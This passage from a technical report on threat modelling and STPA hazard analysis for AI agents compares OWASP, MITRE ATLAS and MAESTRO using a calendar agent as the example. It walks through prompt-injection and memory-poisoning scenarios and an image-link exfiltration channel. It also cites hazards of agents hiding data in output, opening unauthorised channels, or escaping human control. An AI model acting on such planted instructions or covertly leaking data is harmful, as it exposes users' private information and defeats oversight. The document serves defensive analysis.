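The grades do not correspond to low, medium and high likelihood. One incident is enough for a technique to be graded Realized, however many times attackers had tried it. Estimating a probability would require the number of attempts as well as the number of successes, and attackers do not publish their failures. The grade also stays the same when a product's defences improve, because the technique has still worked somewhere.

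Likelihood also depends on the system. Tool poisoning is Realized, but a calendar agent whose developer wrote all three of its tools is much less exposed to it than an agent that downloads tools from a public registry. Tool data poisoning is only Feasible, but anyone who can send the calendar agent's user an invitation can attempt it.

The grade can even depend on how an analyst classifies the attack, although the classification doesn't change how dangerous the attack is. The malicious invitation fits tool data poisoning, which is graded Feasible, as well as indirect prompt injection and prompt infiltration, which are both graded Demonstrated. It also fits the broader category of prompt injection, which is graded Realized.

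Broad entries cause a related problem, because a single grade covers several kinds of attack. Exfiltration through tool calls (AML.T0086) is graded Realized, but the definition covers both malicious tools and legitimate tools under an attacker's control. The real case MITRE cites in its entry on compromised agent tools involved a malicious MCP server. An analyst who wants evidence of theft by planted instructions alone has to check the incidents behind the grade.

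In STPA, even a technique marked Feasible can justify a loss scenario. A team that wants to know how easily its own agent can be compromised has to test it. MITRE (2026) has been preparing code for such tests, beginning with prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, and plans to release it publicly. The team could use the results to estimate how often an attempted attack succeeds, but not how likely an attempt is.

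### Why "Impact" is not a loss

MITRE defines Impact, one of the 16 tactics, as the attacker's attempt to manipulate, interrupt, erode confidence in or destroy AI systems and data. Like the other tactics, it is an aim rather than a loss, which is an outcome that matters to a stakeholder.

The calendar agent shows how an attacker's goals can differ from the losses in a hazard analysis. Loss L-1 is the disclosure of private information, which ATLAS treats under Exfiltration, so a team that took its losses from Impact could leave out the most obvious one. An attacker who steals a list of events that the user has already published succeeds without causing a loss. If planted instructions confuse the agent and it sends the week's appointments to a colleague, L-1 has occurred even though the attacker gets nothing.

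The closest entry to a loss is External Harms (AML.T0048), which has sub-techniques for financial harm, reputational harm, societal harm, harm to users and theft of AI intellectual property. These can serve as a checklist of losses in the first step of STPA, but they are too general to replace that step, since "harm to users" covers both a disclosed diagnosis and a missed lunch. MITRE also defines them all as harms caused by an adversary, so the email to Bob would not qualify, although the user suffers the same disclosure.

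### OWASP entries with and without a counterpart

The table compares the definitions in OWASP's T-list with the July 2026 edition of ATLAS to show where the two catalogues overlap. It also includes ASI08 from the Top 10, because cascading failures go beyond the false information that T5 covers. The matches are unofficial. A "partial" match means that ATLAS covers only some of what OWASP describes.

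| OWASP entry | Closest ATLAS entries | Match |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Memory Poisoning | AML.T0080 | Close |
| T2 Tool Misuse | AML.T0053, AML.T0086, AML.T0101 | Close |
| T3 Privilege Compromise | AML.T0012, AML.T0083 | Partial: stolen credentials, not badly managed roles |
| T4 Resource Overload | AML.T0029, AML.T0034.002 | Close |
| T5 Cascading Hallucination Attacks | None | No entry for errors that spread |
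| T6 Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation | AML.T0051, AML.T0081 | Close |
| T7 Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors | None | No entry for harmful behaviour without an attacker |
| T8 Repudiation and Untraceability | AML.T0092 | Partial: altered chat history, not missing logs |
| T9 Identity Spoofing and Impersonation | AML.T0073, AML.T0091 | Partial: impersonated people and stolen tokens, not forged agent identities |
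| T10 Overwhelming Human in the Loop | AML.T0046 | Partial: wasted review time, not hasty approval |
| T11 Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks | AML.T0050, AML.T0112.000 | Close |
| T12 Agent Communication Poisoning | AML.T0061 | Partial: prompts that copy themselves to other models |
| T13 Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems | AML.T0103, AML.T0108 | Partial: agents under an attacker's control |
| T14 Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems | None | No entry for exploiting trust between agents |
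| T15 Human Manipulation | AML.T0067 | Close |
| T16 Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse | AML.T0110 | Partial: poisoned tools, not flaws in the protocol |
| T17 Supply Chain Compromise | AML.T0010, AML.T0109 | Close |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | None | No entry for faults that spread between agents |

Several of the gaps follow from MITRE's definition of a technique as something an attacker does. This excludes missing logs and an agent's own misreading of its goal, although ATLAS does list logging as a mitigation. The definition does not explain the thin coverage of systems with several agents, which MITRE could expand in a later release.

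T5, T7 and T8 matter for the calendar agent, but T14 and ASI08 don't because it works alone. An analyst who used only ATLAS would find no entry prompting them to look for a mistaken note about Bob or a misread request, and would find missing records covered only as an attacker's attempt to hide something.

ATLAS also has many entries with no OWASP equivalent. Most describe preparation, such as searching for a company's technical documents or asking an agent which tools it has (AML.T0084). These steps help explain how an attacker knew what to write in an invitation, but they rarely correspond to an unsafe control action, so an analyst can usually leave them until the search for loss scenarios.

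## Layered architectures and control structures as starting points

To decide where an entry such as T1 or AML.T0086 applies, an analyst needs a picture of the agent. Security guides usually provide an architecture, which shows the agent's parts, often in layers. STPA uses a control structure, which shows actions and feedback. An architecture is better at showing where an attacker could get in, and a control structure is better at showing which action would do harm. The control structure is the better starting point for hazard analysis, but the analyst has to add some information that only the architecture contains.

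### OWASP's component diagrams

OWASP follows no established threat modelling method in its T-list guide, partly because such methods can put off newcomers. It uses a reference architecture instead, a generic diagram of an agent's parts. The version for a single agent contains:

- an application that works on the user's behalf, often outside a user session
- the input, usually text but sometimes images, sound or video
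- one or more language models
- the services that the agent calls, such as built-in functions, local tools and outside services
- supporting services, namely a store for long-term memory and other data sources.

In the calendar agent, the application is the program that runs the loop, the outside services are the calendar and the mail service, and the memory store holds the scheduling notes. OWASP points out that most developers build planning, memory handling and tool use into one piece of software. An attacker may therefore not need to cross any barrier to get from one box on the diagram to another.

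The multi-agent version adds communication between agents and, optionally, a coordinating agent. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the T-list to such systems. OWASP recommends that teams wanting a full method choose one that suits their organisation and note what MAESTRO adds for agents.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025), published through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, introduced MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome). Huang argues that older methods don't deal adequately with attacks on models or with the unpredictable behaviour of agents. These methods include STRIDE, Microsoft's scheme of six threat types such as spoofing and tampering.

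MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers and lists threats for each. The last column of the table applies the layers to the calendar agent.

| Layer | Contents | Examples of threats | Calendar agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation Models | The core AI model | Inputs crafted to fool the model, hidden triggers | The language model |
| 2. Data Operations | Databases and other data stores | Data theft, data tampering | The scheduling notes |
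| 3. Agent Frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | Malicious libraries, code injection | The program that runs the loop |
| 4. Deployment and Infrastructure | Servers and cloud services | Compromised software images, hijacked computing power | The server that hosts the agent |
| 5. Evaluation and Observability | Testing and monitoring | Falsified monitoring data, leaks through logs | The log of tool calls |
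| 6. Security and Compliance | Security controls across all the other layers | Evasion or takeover of AI security agents | Any check on tool calls |
| 7. Agent Ecosystem | Applications, users and other agents | Tool misuse, goal manipulation, impersonation | The user, the colleagues and the outside services |

Layer 6 fits the calendar agent poorly. Huang assumes that AI agents also do security work, and every threat in that layer concerns such agents. A simple program that refuses to email private titles would belong in Layer 6, but none of the threats there covers how it might fail.

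Huang assigns threats to layers mainly by the part under attack. Denial of service appears in four layers because an attacker can overload the data stores, the framework, the servers or the monitoring. The assignment is sometimes less clear, as with training data poisoning, which Huang lists under both layer 1 and layer 2. Two analysts could therefore reasonably file the same attack under different layers.

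A separate list covers threats that cross layers: supply chain attacks, movement from one compromised part to another, privilege escalation, data leakage, and misaligned goals that spread between agents. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and uses that access to alter the agent's data store, which poisons the model's next update.

To use MAESTRO, a team first divides its system among the layers. It then works through each layer's threats, looks for threats that cross layers, and rates them all by likelihood and impact. Finally, it plans countermeasures, implements them and monitors the results.

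The layers may soon change. Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June, has ten layers in three domains. Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026) describes the underlying architecture, in which layers 1 to 3 cover infrastructure, intelligence and knowledge, layers 4 to 7 cover agency, environment and execution, and layers 8 to 10 cover governance and accountability. If teams adopt the new version, hazard log entries labelled only "layer 7" will be ambiguous.

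The same threat number can also refer to different threats in different catalogues. *Threat Taxonomy*, a reference for work with MAESTRO, keeps OWASP's T1 to T15 but uses T16 to T47 for additional threats in each layer, so its T17 may not be OWASP's supply chain entry.

### The calendar agent's control structure

The simple diagram in the background section had a user, an agent and two outside services. A fuller control structure also needs the operator (the company that deploys and configures the agent) and the people its actions affect. The version below includes a policy check between the agent and its tools, as Doshi and colleagues propose. The check intercepts each call before it takes effect and runs outside the agent so that the model can't simply ignore it.

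| Controller | What it controls | Actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Agent and policy check | Chooses the model and tools, writes the instructions, sets permissions and rules | Logs, reports of blocked calls, complaints |
| User | Agent | Makes requests, approves new times, states preferences | Proposals and reports from the agent |
| Agent | Calendar and mail service | `update_event`, `send_email` | Events from `list_events`, error messages, refusals by the policy check |
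| Policy check | The agent's tool calls | Allows a call, blocks it or holds it for the user's approval | The call's inputs, any privacy labels, the user's answer |
| Attendees and other outsiders | Entries in the user's calendar | Send, accept or decline invitations | Calendar notifications and emails |

The agent's process model is inside the agent's box. The tools carry out the agent's commands and return feedback, so in control engineering terms they are both actuators and sensors.

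Writing out the feedback column shows that none of the three tools reads incoming mail. The agent can email Bob to ask for another time, but his answer goes to the user's inbox, where the agent can't see it. This is one way the agent could keep negotiating after everyone has agreed. No attacker is involved, and an inventory of parts would not draw attention to the problem, because it lists only the parts that exist.

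The last row matters for security because an outsider has no authority over the agent, but the text of an outsider's invitation still travels up to it as feedback through `list_events`. In an indirect prompt injection, the agent treats that feedback as a command. Analysts should therefore record who can write to each feedback path as well as where it leads.

### The same three entries on each picture

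Memory poisoning (T1), tool misuse (T2) and supply chain compromise (T17) appear in quite different places on the three diagrams. The placements are approximate because MAESTRO uses its own names for threats.

| Entry | OWASP's components | MAESTRO | Control structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 Memory Poisoning | The memory store and the current context | No entry with this name; the closest is data tampering in layer 2 | The agent's process model |
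| T2 Tool Misuse | The calls to services | Agent tool misuse in layer 7 | The agent's actions on the calendar and mail service |
| T17 Supply Chain Compromise | Any part | Supply chain attacks in layer 3 and across layers | No fixed place unless the analyst adds suppliers |

For T1, MAESTRO focuses the analysis on the data store. That is useful if an attacker could break in and edit the notes, but a malicious invitation can corrupt them without a break-in. The control structure covers both routes because both change the agent's process model.

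Huang describes T2 as someone manipulating an agent into using its tools in unintended ways. An analyst can see from this that `send_email` needs attention, but not which emails are dangerous. In the control structure, `send_email` is a specific action, so the analyst can check it against STPA's four ways an action can be unsafe.

A layered architecture can accommodate some accidents. Huang's cross-layer "data leakage" covers sensitive data from one layer being exposed through another, which can happen without an attacker. The email to Bob about the medical appointment would fit. But a password that appears in a log would get the same label, and in neither case could the analyst tell from the label what the agent should have done differently. Layer 5 is about monitoring, but most of its threats are attacks on existing monitoring. A team could go through all of them without noticing that the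 agent never sees Bob's reply.

For T17, the layered architecture is more useful than the control structure. Suppose the agent and the policy check depend on the same software library, and an attacker slips malicious code into an update. The control structure shows two separate boxes, one restraining the other, which wrongly suggests that they are independent. An analyst who works through layer 3 has to list the libraries and is much more likely to notice that one compromise would affect both.

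### What STPA studies of AI systems have found

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a coding agent inside a generic AI company. It defines loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably constrain, audit, reverse or stop an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Its control structure has three controllers: a safety and security function, a software engineer and the agent. The process they control is the company's codebase.

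One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match what the deployed model can do. One unsafe control action that leads to this hazard is the safety function stopping the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. The company's approval procedure might take too long, or the warning might wait in a queue. Nothing has to break in either case, so an analyst who looked only for faulty or compromised parts would probably miss both.

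Carlucci and colleagues also applied two related methods. With STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), they looked for gaps in the law and in AI companies' published safety frameworks. They found a named controller with authority to expand an agent's deployment, but none with authority to reduce it. They acknowledge that such a controller may exist inside the companies, but outsiders can't verify this.

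They used FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) to examine how ordinary variations in people's work could combine to cause harm. For example, a company might grant more exceptions to its rules, drop alerts that rarely find anything, and give the same reviewers more code to check. Each change may be reasonable, but together they can weaken all the safeguards at once.

Their FRAM model includes the infrastructure that gives the agent computing power and network access and also supports the logging system. The three controllers in their STPA model don't include this shared dependency. They deliberately kept that model abstract, so STPA may still be able to represent infrastructure, but the omission shows how easily a control structure can leave it out.

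The other studies vary in purpose and depth:

- *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) covers a research agent of unknown trustworthiness that could leak an AI company's code. Its purpose is to demonstrate the method and to identify causes that a company could use to check its safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough.
- Barrett and colleagues developed prompts for finding causes of lost control and tried them on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.
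- *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) turns STPA on an AI tool that itself performs hazard analyses. The controllers include the language model, a layer of validators and an on-call engineer. Among the hazards are a model call that nobody logs and a report that goes out by email while validation errors remain unresolved.
- Hong and colleagues found so few controllers in their trail-recommendation application that they had to design a control structure before they could analyse it. Their first design had a monitoring dashboard, but the analysis revealed that nothing ensured that anyone would look at it.

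Doshi and colleagues also checked their result formally. They modelled the tools and rules in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic, and used its analyser to search all sequences of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences in which private data leaked into an external email. It found none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule an event and notify the attendees. This is good evidence that the rules allow useful work, but the check assumes that the privacy labels are correct, and it was done on a model rather than a running agent.

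These studies show that analysts can apply STPA to AI systems and use it to find plausible problems outside the model, but not that the problems are common or that the analysis prevented any. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, did not confirm that the hazards they identified occur in practice, and declined to rank them because the necessary data is not public.

### Is a control structure the better scaffold?

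The case for starting from a control structure rests on four claims:

1. Hazard analysts need to find unsafe actions and missing feedback.
2. A control structure shows these better than layers do.
3. Serious accidents with agents come mainly from interactions between working parts.
4. Analysts can recover later whatever the control structure leaves out.

The need to find unsafe actions comes from STPA's aim, so it matters little to someone with a different aim. A security team that must decide which servers and libraries to protect has good reason to prefer layers. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, praise MAESTRO as a conceptual map for capturing attack surfaces, a different task from finding unsafe actions.

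The calendar example supports the claim that control structures show actions and feedback better than layered architectures do, since the missing path for Bob's reply became visible only once feedback had its own column. This advantage may shrink, because the Cloud Security Alliance now adds control relationships to a layered architecture. It describes an "Agentic Control Plane" through which an agent's owner monitors and governs all ten layers.

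There is little evidence that interactions cause most serious accidents with agents. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* repeats the STPA view that most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control. The GitHub leak and the email to Bob fit that view, but the leak is a single incident and the email is hypothetical, so neither shows how often interactions cause accidents compared with, for example, a malicious tool. The choice of scaffold does not require that interactions cause most accidents, only that they can cause them and that layers make such accidents hard to find.

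The most doubtful claim is that analysts can recover the missing parts. Defenders of STPA can reply that its loss scenarios bring components back in, and Barrett and colleagues show how. They sort causes by their place in the control loop: the controller's decision procedure, its process model, the actuators, the sensors, delays and the controlled process. A poisoned email tool that secretly copies in an attacker is then a faulty actuator, and a compromised model is a faulty decision procedure. Analysts can place every T17 attack on the calendar agent this way.

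The reply works for a single component but less well for a shared one, because analysts look for loss scenarios one unsafe control action at a time. They may list a compromised library as a cause of a bad email and again as a cause of a failed policy check without realising that one event would produce both. Barrett and colleagues' framework also covers only the operating phase of a simple control system, but malicious components often enter earlier, while developers are building the agent.

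Control structures also depend on judgement, and Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different ones from the same sources. With layers, analysts share the same headings but can still disagree about which layer a threat belongs to.

No published study appears to have compared what analysts find when they use each scaffold on the same agent. The closest is *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), which scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats. OWASP's agentic guidance ranked first, with 65.3 per cent coverage overall. The paper also reports that no framework covers a majority of any single category of threat. Both statements cannot be true if they use the same measure, so the percentage is safer to use for ranking the frameworks than as a share of threats covered. The study also measures how well documents address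 a list of threats, rather than how many hazards analysts find with them.

Since no direct test is available, it is sensible to start with the control structure and add an inventory taken from the layers. For every box in the control structure, the analyst records what it runs on, who supplies its software and which credentials it uses, then looks for entries that appear more than once. If the calendar agent and its policy check share a server, the analyst should assume that an attacker who takes over that server can bypass the check. The operator can then decide whether to move the check to another server.

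## From an attack entry to a loss: how the mapping is made

Once analysts have a control structure and an inventory of its parts, they can place catalogue entries on the structure. The mapping is the recorded set of links from these entries to loss scenarios, unsafe control actions, hazards and losses. A team can use it to see which attacks could lead to a loss it cares about, and how that loss could happen without an attacker.

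### What a mapping records

An entry normally comes in at the bottom of the chain, as a cause in a loss scenario. The scenario explains why an unsafe control action occurs, the action leads to a hazard, and the hazard leads to a loss if conditions are bad enough. For the calendar agent, one complete chain looks like this:

- Entry: T1, Memory Poisoning (OWASP, version 1.1).
- Loss scenario: a stranger's invitation leads the agent to save the note "send all schedule changes to this outside address as well", and the agent follows the note at the next conflict.
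- Unsafe control action: the agent emails the title of a private event to someone who is not attending it.
- Hazard: unauthorized people can read private event details (H-1).
- Loss: disclosure of private information (L-1).

Each step is a claim that somebody can check by reading the code, testing the model or asking the user how much the disclosure would matter. If the code keeps invitations away from the notes, this chain breaks near the start, but the unsafe control action stays on the list because other causes can produce it.

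Some attacks don't fit the pattern. T2 (Tool Misuse) covers both a cause and an unsafe action, so the analyst has to separate the planted text, which is the cause, from the call it produces, which is the unsafe action. Other attacks lead to a hazard without any unsafe action by the agent. A poisoned email tool belongs in a loss scenario that explains why a safe action goes wrong. An attacker with a stolen mail token becomes a second controller of the mail service, and the unsafe action is the attacker's.

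### Why a two-column table misleads

One entry can cause several unsafe actions, each of which can also have other causes. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of failures and demonstrated weaknesses involving agents and similar AI systems. It labels the 451 records within OWASP's scope with codes from the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Those records carry 964 codes, or about two each, and 350 of the records have more than one. The figures show that an event usually falls under more than one heading, but they do not show how often attacks combine, because some of the multiple coding comes from overlap between OWASP's headings and fixed rules supplied many of the codes.

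The higher links branch too. In the analysis by Carlucci and colleagues, an engineer's failure to shut down an unresponsive model contributes to four hazards. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* connects one hazard, an agent sending sensitive data to outsiders, to four losses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) matches 55 threats to insurance cover. It reports that two attacks that look alike to a security specialist can fall under different kinds of policy, while direct and indirect prompt injection are almost always grouped together.

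Suppose a team reduces the mapping to a two-column table of threats and hazards, in which one row pairs T1 with H-1. The operator installs a check that keeps private titles out of emails, and someone marks the row as closed. But a poisoned note could also contain an instruction to write the reason for every change into the meeting's description, where the other attendees can read it. The table doesn't show this route, which goes through `update_event`, because it leaves out the agent's actions.

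Two columns also can't show whether causes are alternatives or have to occur together. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) uses attack trees to show this. The root of each tree is a harmful outcome. To cause it, an attacker must achieve every objective on the level below, and any one of the techniques listed under an objective is enough to achieve that objective.

Their example is a developer who runs a booking platform and lets OpenClaw, the open-source agent, answer support emails. A malicious customer hides instructions in an email to obtain other customers' records. The attack succeeds only if the agent follows the instructions and the records get out. They can leave through a shell command, an email, or an image link that the messaging app loads automatically when it appears in the agent's chat reply. Cutting the shell off from the network closes only the first channel.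 The agent has to read customers' emails to do its job, so the defence must cover the other channels too.

A table with threats in its first column also has no row for the email to Bob, which no threat caused.

### Working forward from an entry

No published mapping appears to trace OWASP or ATLAS entries through unsafe control actions to hazards. Van hamme and colleagues come closest, but they do not examine the different ways in which each control action could be unsafe. The following procedure adds catalogue entries to the steps of STPA. It runs in two directions, and the forward pass takes each entry in turn:

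1. Record the entry's number, its catalogue version and a one-sentence definition.
2. Decide what the entry would corrupt: a control action on its way to a tool, the feedback on its way back, the agent's beliefs (its context and memory) or the way it chooses actions. If the entry affects another controller, such as the user, examine that controller's actions instead.
3. Check that this agent has a route for the attack, and note who could use it.
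4. Take every action that depends on the corrupted part and go through the four ways in which it could be unsafe.
5. Follow each unsafe action to a hazard and a loss, and write the scenario in a sentence or two. If no hazard follows, record that and the reason.

In T1, the attacker corrupts one of the agent's beliefs, and anyone who can send the user an invitation may be able to do this. Two of the agent's tools depend on the notes, so a false note could make the agent move a meeting without asking, leave an attendee out of the notifications, or send the notifications to an extra address. T1 can therefore lead to both hazards, through several actions.

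### Working backward from an unsafe action

The backward pass takes each unsafe control action in turn:

1. List the conditions that have to hold for the action to occur.
2. Look for ordinary causes of each condition, such as missing feedback, an outdated note, an unclear instruction or a plain mistake by the model.
3. Attach the catalogue entries that could bring about the same conditions.
4. Ask what could go wrong after a correct call, such as a tool that does something other than what the agent requested.
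5. Compare the links with those from the forward pass, and investigate any that turned up in only one direction.

For an email to reveal an event's private title to someone who isn't attending, the title must be in the context, the model must include it in the text, and nothing must remove it before the email is sent. The agent always meets the first condition, because it has to list the events to find a conflict. The second can result from an instruction to explain every change, or from the model failing to recognise the title as sensitive. The analyst adds the attacks, such as a planted instruction or a poisoned note, only after identifying these causes.

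The analyst considers ordinary causes before catalogue entries because, after finding an attack that explains an action, they may stop looking for other causes. Ordinary causes are also too common to leave out. Among the records collected by Kumar and colleagues, 336 concern generative AI systems that themselves acted. Of these, 81 involve real harm, including 34 with no adversary. The records are public disclosures, so these counts do not estimate how often failures happen with or without an adversary. Kumar and colleagues also work for a company that sells security products for agents.

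### The calendar agent in twelve cells

Three tools, each with four ways of being unsafe, give 12 cells. OWASP's decision path left 14 entries for the calendar agent. Removing T11 (code execution) and T16 (protocol abuse) leaves 12, assuming that the developer has not used MCP or a similar protocol.

Two entries, T6 (Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation) and T17 (Supply Chain Compromise), apply to every unsafe action, because a planted instruction or a malicious library could make the agent do, omit or delay almost anything. The table therefore leaves them out. H-2 is the hazard that the calendar no longer matches what the attendees know.

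| Tool and way of being unsafe | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Other entries | A cause that needs no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list_events`, not given | The agent does not look at the calendar again after an update that failed | H-2 | T4 | The error message never reaches the model |
| `list_events`, given | None found | | | |
| `list_events`, wrong time or order | The agent lists the events before another person joins the meeting, and later notifies only the earlier attendees | H-2 | None | The user takes a day to approve the new time |
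| `list_events`, wrong duration | Does not apply to a single call | | | |
| `update_event`, not given | The agent announces a new time but never changes the event | H-2 | T4 | The model ends the task after sending the emails |
| `update_event`, given | The agent moves a meeting that has nothing to do with the conflict, or copies a private title into a description that others can read | H-2, H-1 | T1, T2, T9 | The model confuses two meetings with the same title |
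| `update_event`, wrong time or order | The agent moves a meeting before the user has agreed, while the attendees still expect the old time | H-2 | T1, T5 | A note that Bob's meetings can move without asking is out of date |
| `update_event`, wrong duration | The agent announces a change to ten weekly meetings and stops after moving three | H-2 | T4 | The loop reaches its limit on steps |
| `send_email`, not given | The agent moves a meeting and sends no email to one of the attendees | H-2 | T1, T4, T5 | The model overlooks a name in a long list |
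| `send_email`, given | The agent emails the title of a private event to someone who is not attending it | H-1 | T1, T2, T7, T9 | The model explains the reason for the change |
| `send_email`, wrong time or order | The agent announces a new time, and the calendar update then fails | H-2 | None | The developer's instructions do not fix the order |
| `send_email`, wrong duration | The agent goes on negotiating after the attendees have agreed on a time | H-2 | None | The agent cannot read the replies |

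Ten of the 12 cells contain an unsafe action, and each of the ten has at least one cause that needs no attacker. The two cells without an unsafe action also have no entry. Another three have no entry except T6 and T17: the outdated list of attendees, the announcement before a failed update and the endless negotiation. All three concern timing or duration. An analyst would find them by checking the order of the calls and the feedback the agent receives, but probably not by reading about attacks.

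Four of the 12 entries reach no cell:

- T3 (Privilege Compromise) has no cell because the agent's token opens only the user's own calendar. With a company-wide token, `list_events` could show the user a colleague's private events. The analyst would then have to fill the second row of the table and attach T3 to it.
- T8 (Repudiation and Untraceability) doesn't cause a call. It prevents people from finding out why the agent made one.
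- T10 (Overwhelming Human in the Loop) affects the user's approvals, which need four cells of their own.
- T15 (Human Manipulation) also works through the user, who might miss a meeting because the agent falsely reported that it had moved.

An entry without a cell may still be harmful. It may concern a controller that the table leaves out, or depend on a design decision that could change.

Filling in the cells can also reveal a missing hazard. If the agent never looks at the calendar after the user's edit, the conflict remains and the user may miss one of the two meetings (L-2). Neither H-1 nor H-2 describes a double booking, so in a fuller analysis the analyst would return to the first step of STPA and add it as a hazard.

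### From hazards to rules that a program can enforce

Doshi and colleagues analyse the original calendar agent, which has no long-term memory, and go further by turning the results into enforceable rules. They derive the losses from what stakeholders value, without a threat catalogue. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees, who are indirect stakeholders, value timely communication, so another loss is a delay in hearing about changes. Doshi and colleagues then ask which system behaviours could lead to each loss and which losses are important enough to address.

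This gives two requirements in ordinary language. REQ1 limits notification emails to essential event details and excludes private information unless the user authorises it. REQ2 requires the agent to promptly tell all other attendees about any change to an event.

A model may or may not follow such requirements, and no program can check a phrase like "essential details". Doshi and colleagues therefore refine each one into a specification:

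- SPEC1 makes all details of an event private to people who aren't attending it. Anything derived from those details is at least as private, so the agent can't get around the rule by writing "a hospital visit" instead of the title. Each `send_email` call must exclude data that is private to the recipient.
- SPEC2 requires the agent to follow each `update_event` call directly with one `send_email` to every attendee.

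SPEC1 restricts where information can flow, and SPEC2 restricts the order of calls. A policy check outside the agent would enforce both, using four tiers of rules:

| Tier | What the check does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses a flow automatically | Private data may not go into `send_email` |
| Mustlist | Requires a flow | An email to each attendee must follow an update |
| Allowlist | Permits a flow without asking the user | The first notification to each attendee after an update |
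| Confirmation | Leaves the decision to the user | Including private information in an email |

Developers can choose how strict to be. The most cautious policy described forbids `send_email` once the agent has called `list_events`. That would keep private titles out of emails but also block most notifications. A less strict policy hides unrelated events from the model before it writes the email. Another requires confirmation only when the recipient is outside the company.

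The check needs a way to identify private data. Doshi and colleagues propose extending MCP so that every tool has labels for what it can do, how confidential its data is and how far its output can be trusted. The check could then stop private data from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world, and prompt the user when a label is "unsure". They think developers can probably trust the labels of in-house tools, but tools from an open market would need some form of certification. If the calendar agent adopted this scheme, T16 would have to be included in the analysis again, because the check would let a medical appointment's title be sent out if the appointment were wrongly labelled "public".

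In the Alloy model, each hazardous flow is a condition that is either true or false. `private_leak`, for example, is true if private data reaches a tool that isn't authorised to receive it. The analyser found no leak once the rules applied, but it searched only up to a fixed number of steps, so it could not rule out a leak that takes more.

The result rests on only a short position paper about one toy agent. The program that would intercept real tool calls was still a plan, as were measurements of how many risky interactions the method covers and how often it would interrupt the user. Whether developers could write and maintain the labels with reasonable effort was also an open question.

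Comparing the specifications with the 12 cells also reveals two gaps. SPEC2 requires an email directly after each `update_event` call, whether or not the update succeeded. As worded, it does not let the agent call `list_events` first to check the result, and it could force the agent to announce a time that the calendar never accepted. SPEC1 covers only `send_email`, so a private title could still go into a shared event's description unless the developer also labels `update_event` as a tool that writes to outsiders.

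Within its range, though, SPEC1 would stop accidental and malicious disclosures alike, although its authors never consulted a list of attacks.

### Whether to read the catalogue before or after fixing the losses

That result favours analysts who want to define the losses before they open a catalogue. Their main concern is scope. The losses depend on what this agent's stakeholders value, and the catalogue is written without knowledge of them. If the catalogue comes first, its headings are likely to become the outline of the analysis, which may then miss whatever the catalogue leaves out, such as accidents and omissions. The scope would also change with each new edition.

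Van hamme and colleagues first identify the system's assets, then ask what would happen if a given source of trouble compromised each asset's confidentiality, integrity or availability. They consult OWASP, MITRE and other catalogues only when they build the attack trees. Their sources of trouble include accidents, which led them to a case that a list of attacks would probably not have suggested. In that case, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a database command that omits the word "unpaid", so it cancels the paid bookings too. Customers receive false cancellation notices, and the payment system tries to refund them.

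*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* works in the opposite order. It assumes that a threat model already exists and derives 18 hazards from that model. Three of these are that the agent sends sensitive data to outsiders, that it sets up unauthorised communication channels, and that it hides sensitive data in harmless-looking output. The second and third are largely ways of bringing about the first, so in the scheme used here they would be causes. Those who argue for starting with losses fear this result, where the list of hazards follows the structure of the list of threats.

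But the same example supports the other side. Few analysts would think of data hidden in harmless-looking output unless they knew how attackers work. They can't always repair the omission later, when they search for loss scenarios. An analyst who didn't know the image-link trick that carried customer records out of the booking platform would draw the agent's chat reply only as feedback to the user. The control structure wouldn't show the reply as a way of sending data to outsiders, so nobody would ask how it could be unsafe. Van hamme and colleagues accept that their trees can be only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the catalogues consulted.

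Catalogues are incomplete too. Nguyen and colleagues identified five threats to multi-agent systems that none of their 16 frameworks covers. Reading more catalogues helps, but analysts still need to reason from the system itself.

The two sides are partly talking about different things, since the argument from scope concerns losses and the argument from ignorance concerns causes and channels. A team can respect both by defining the losses and hazards first, filling in the cells without the catalogue, and then reading the catalogue and revising anything except the existing losses. It can add a control action, a feedback path or a hazard whenever an entry reveals one, but it should add a loss only if a stakeholder agrees that the outcome matters.

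A list of harms is better than a list of attacks for checking the losses themselves. *AgentDoG* (2026) contains a list of harms for agents. It includes privacy and financial harm, as well as harm from an agent that does its job badly or fails to act, which covers the missed meetings in L-2.

No published study appears to have compared the two orders on the same agent. A team can collect some evidence itself by marking every item it added only after reading the catalogue. If the marked items are all causes, reading the catalogue late did little harm, but if they include many new control actions or hazards, the team should consult it earlier next time.

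### How far analysts agree

Two competent analysts may still produce different mappings. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) defines repeatability as different analysts reaching the same results with the same method and system. The study did not measure repeatability, but it observes that control structures vary with the analyst's perspective, and that this affects everything built on them. It also reports that written modelling steps guided the researchers' work and led them to confirm details in the source material, which is a reason to write down the mapping procedure as well.

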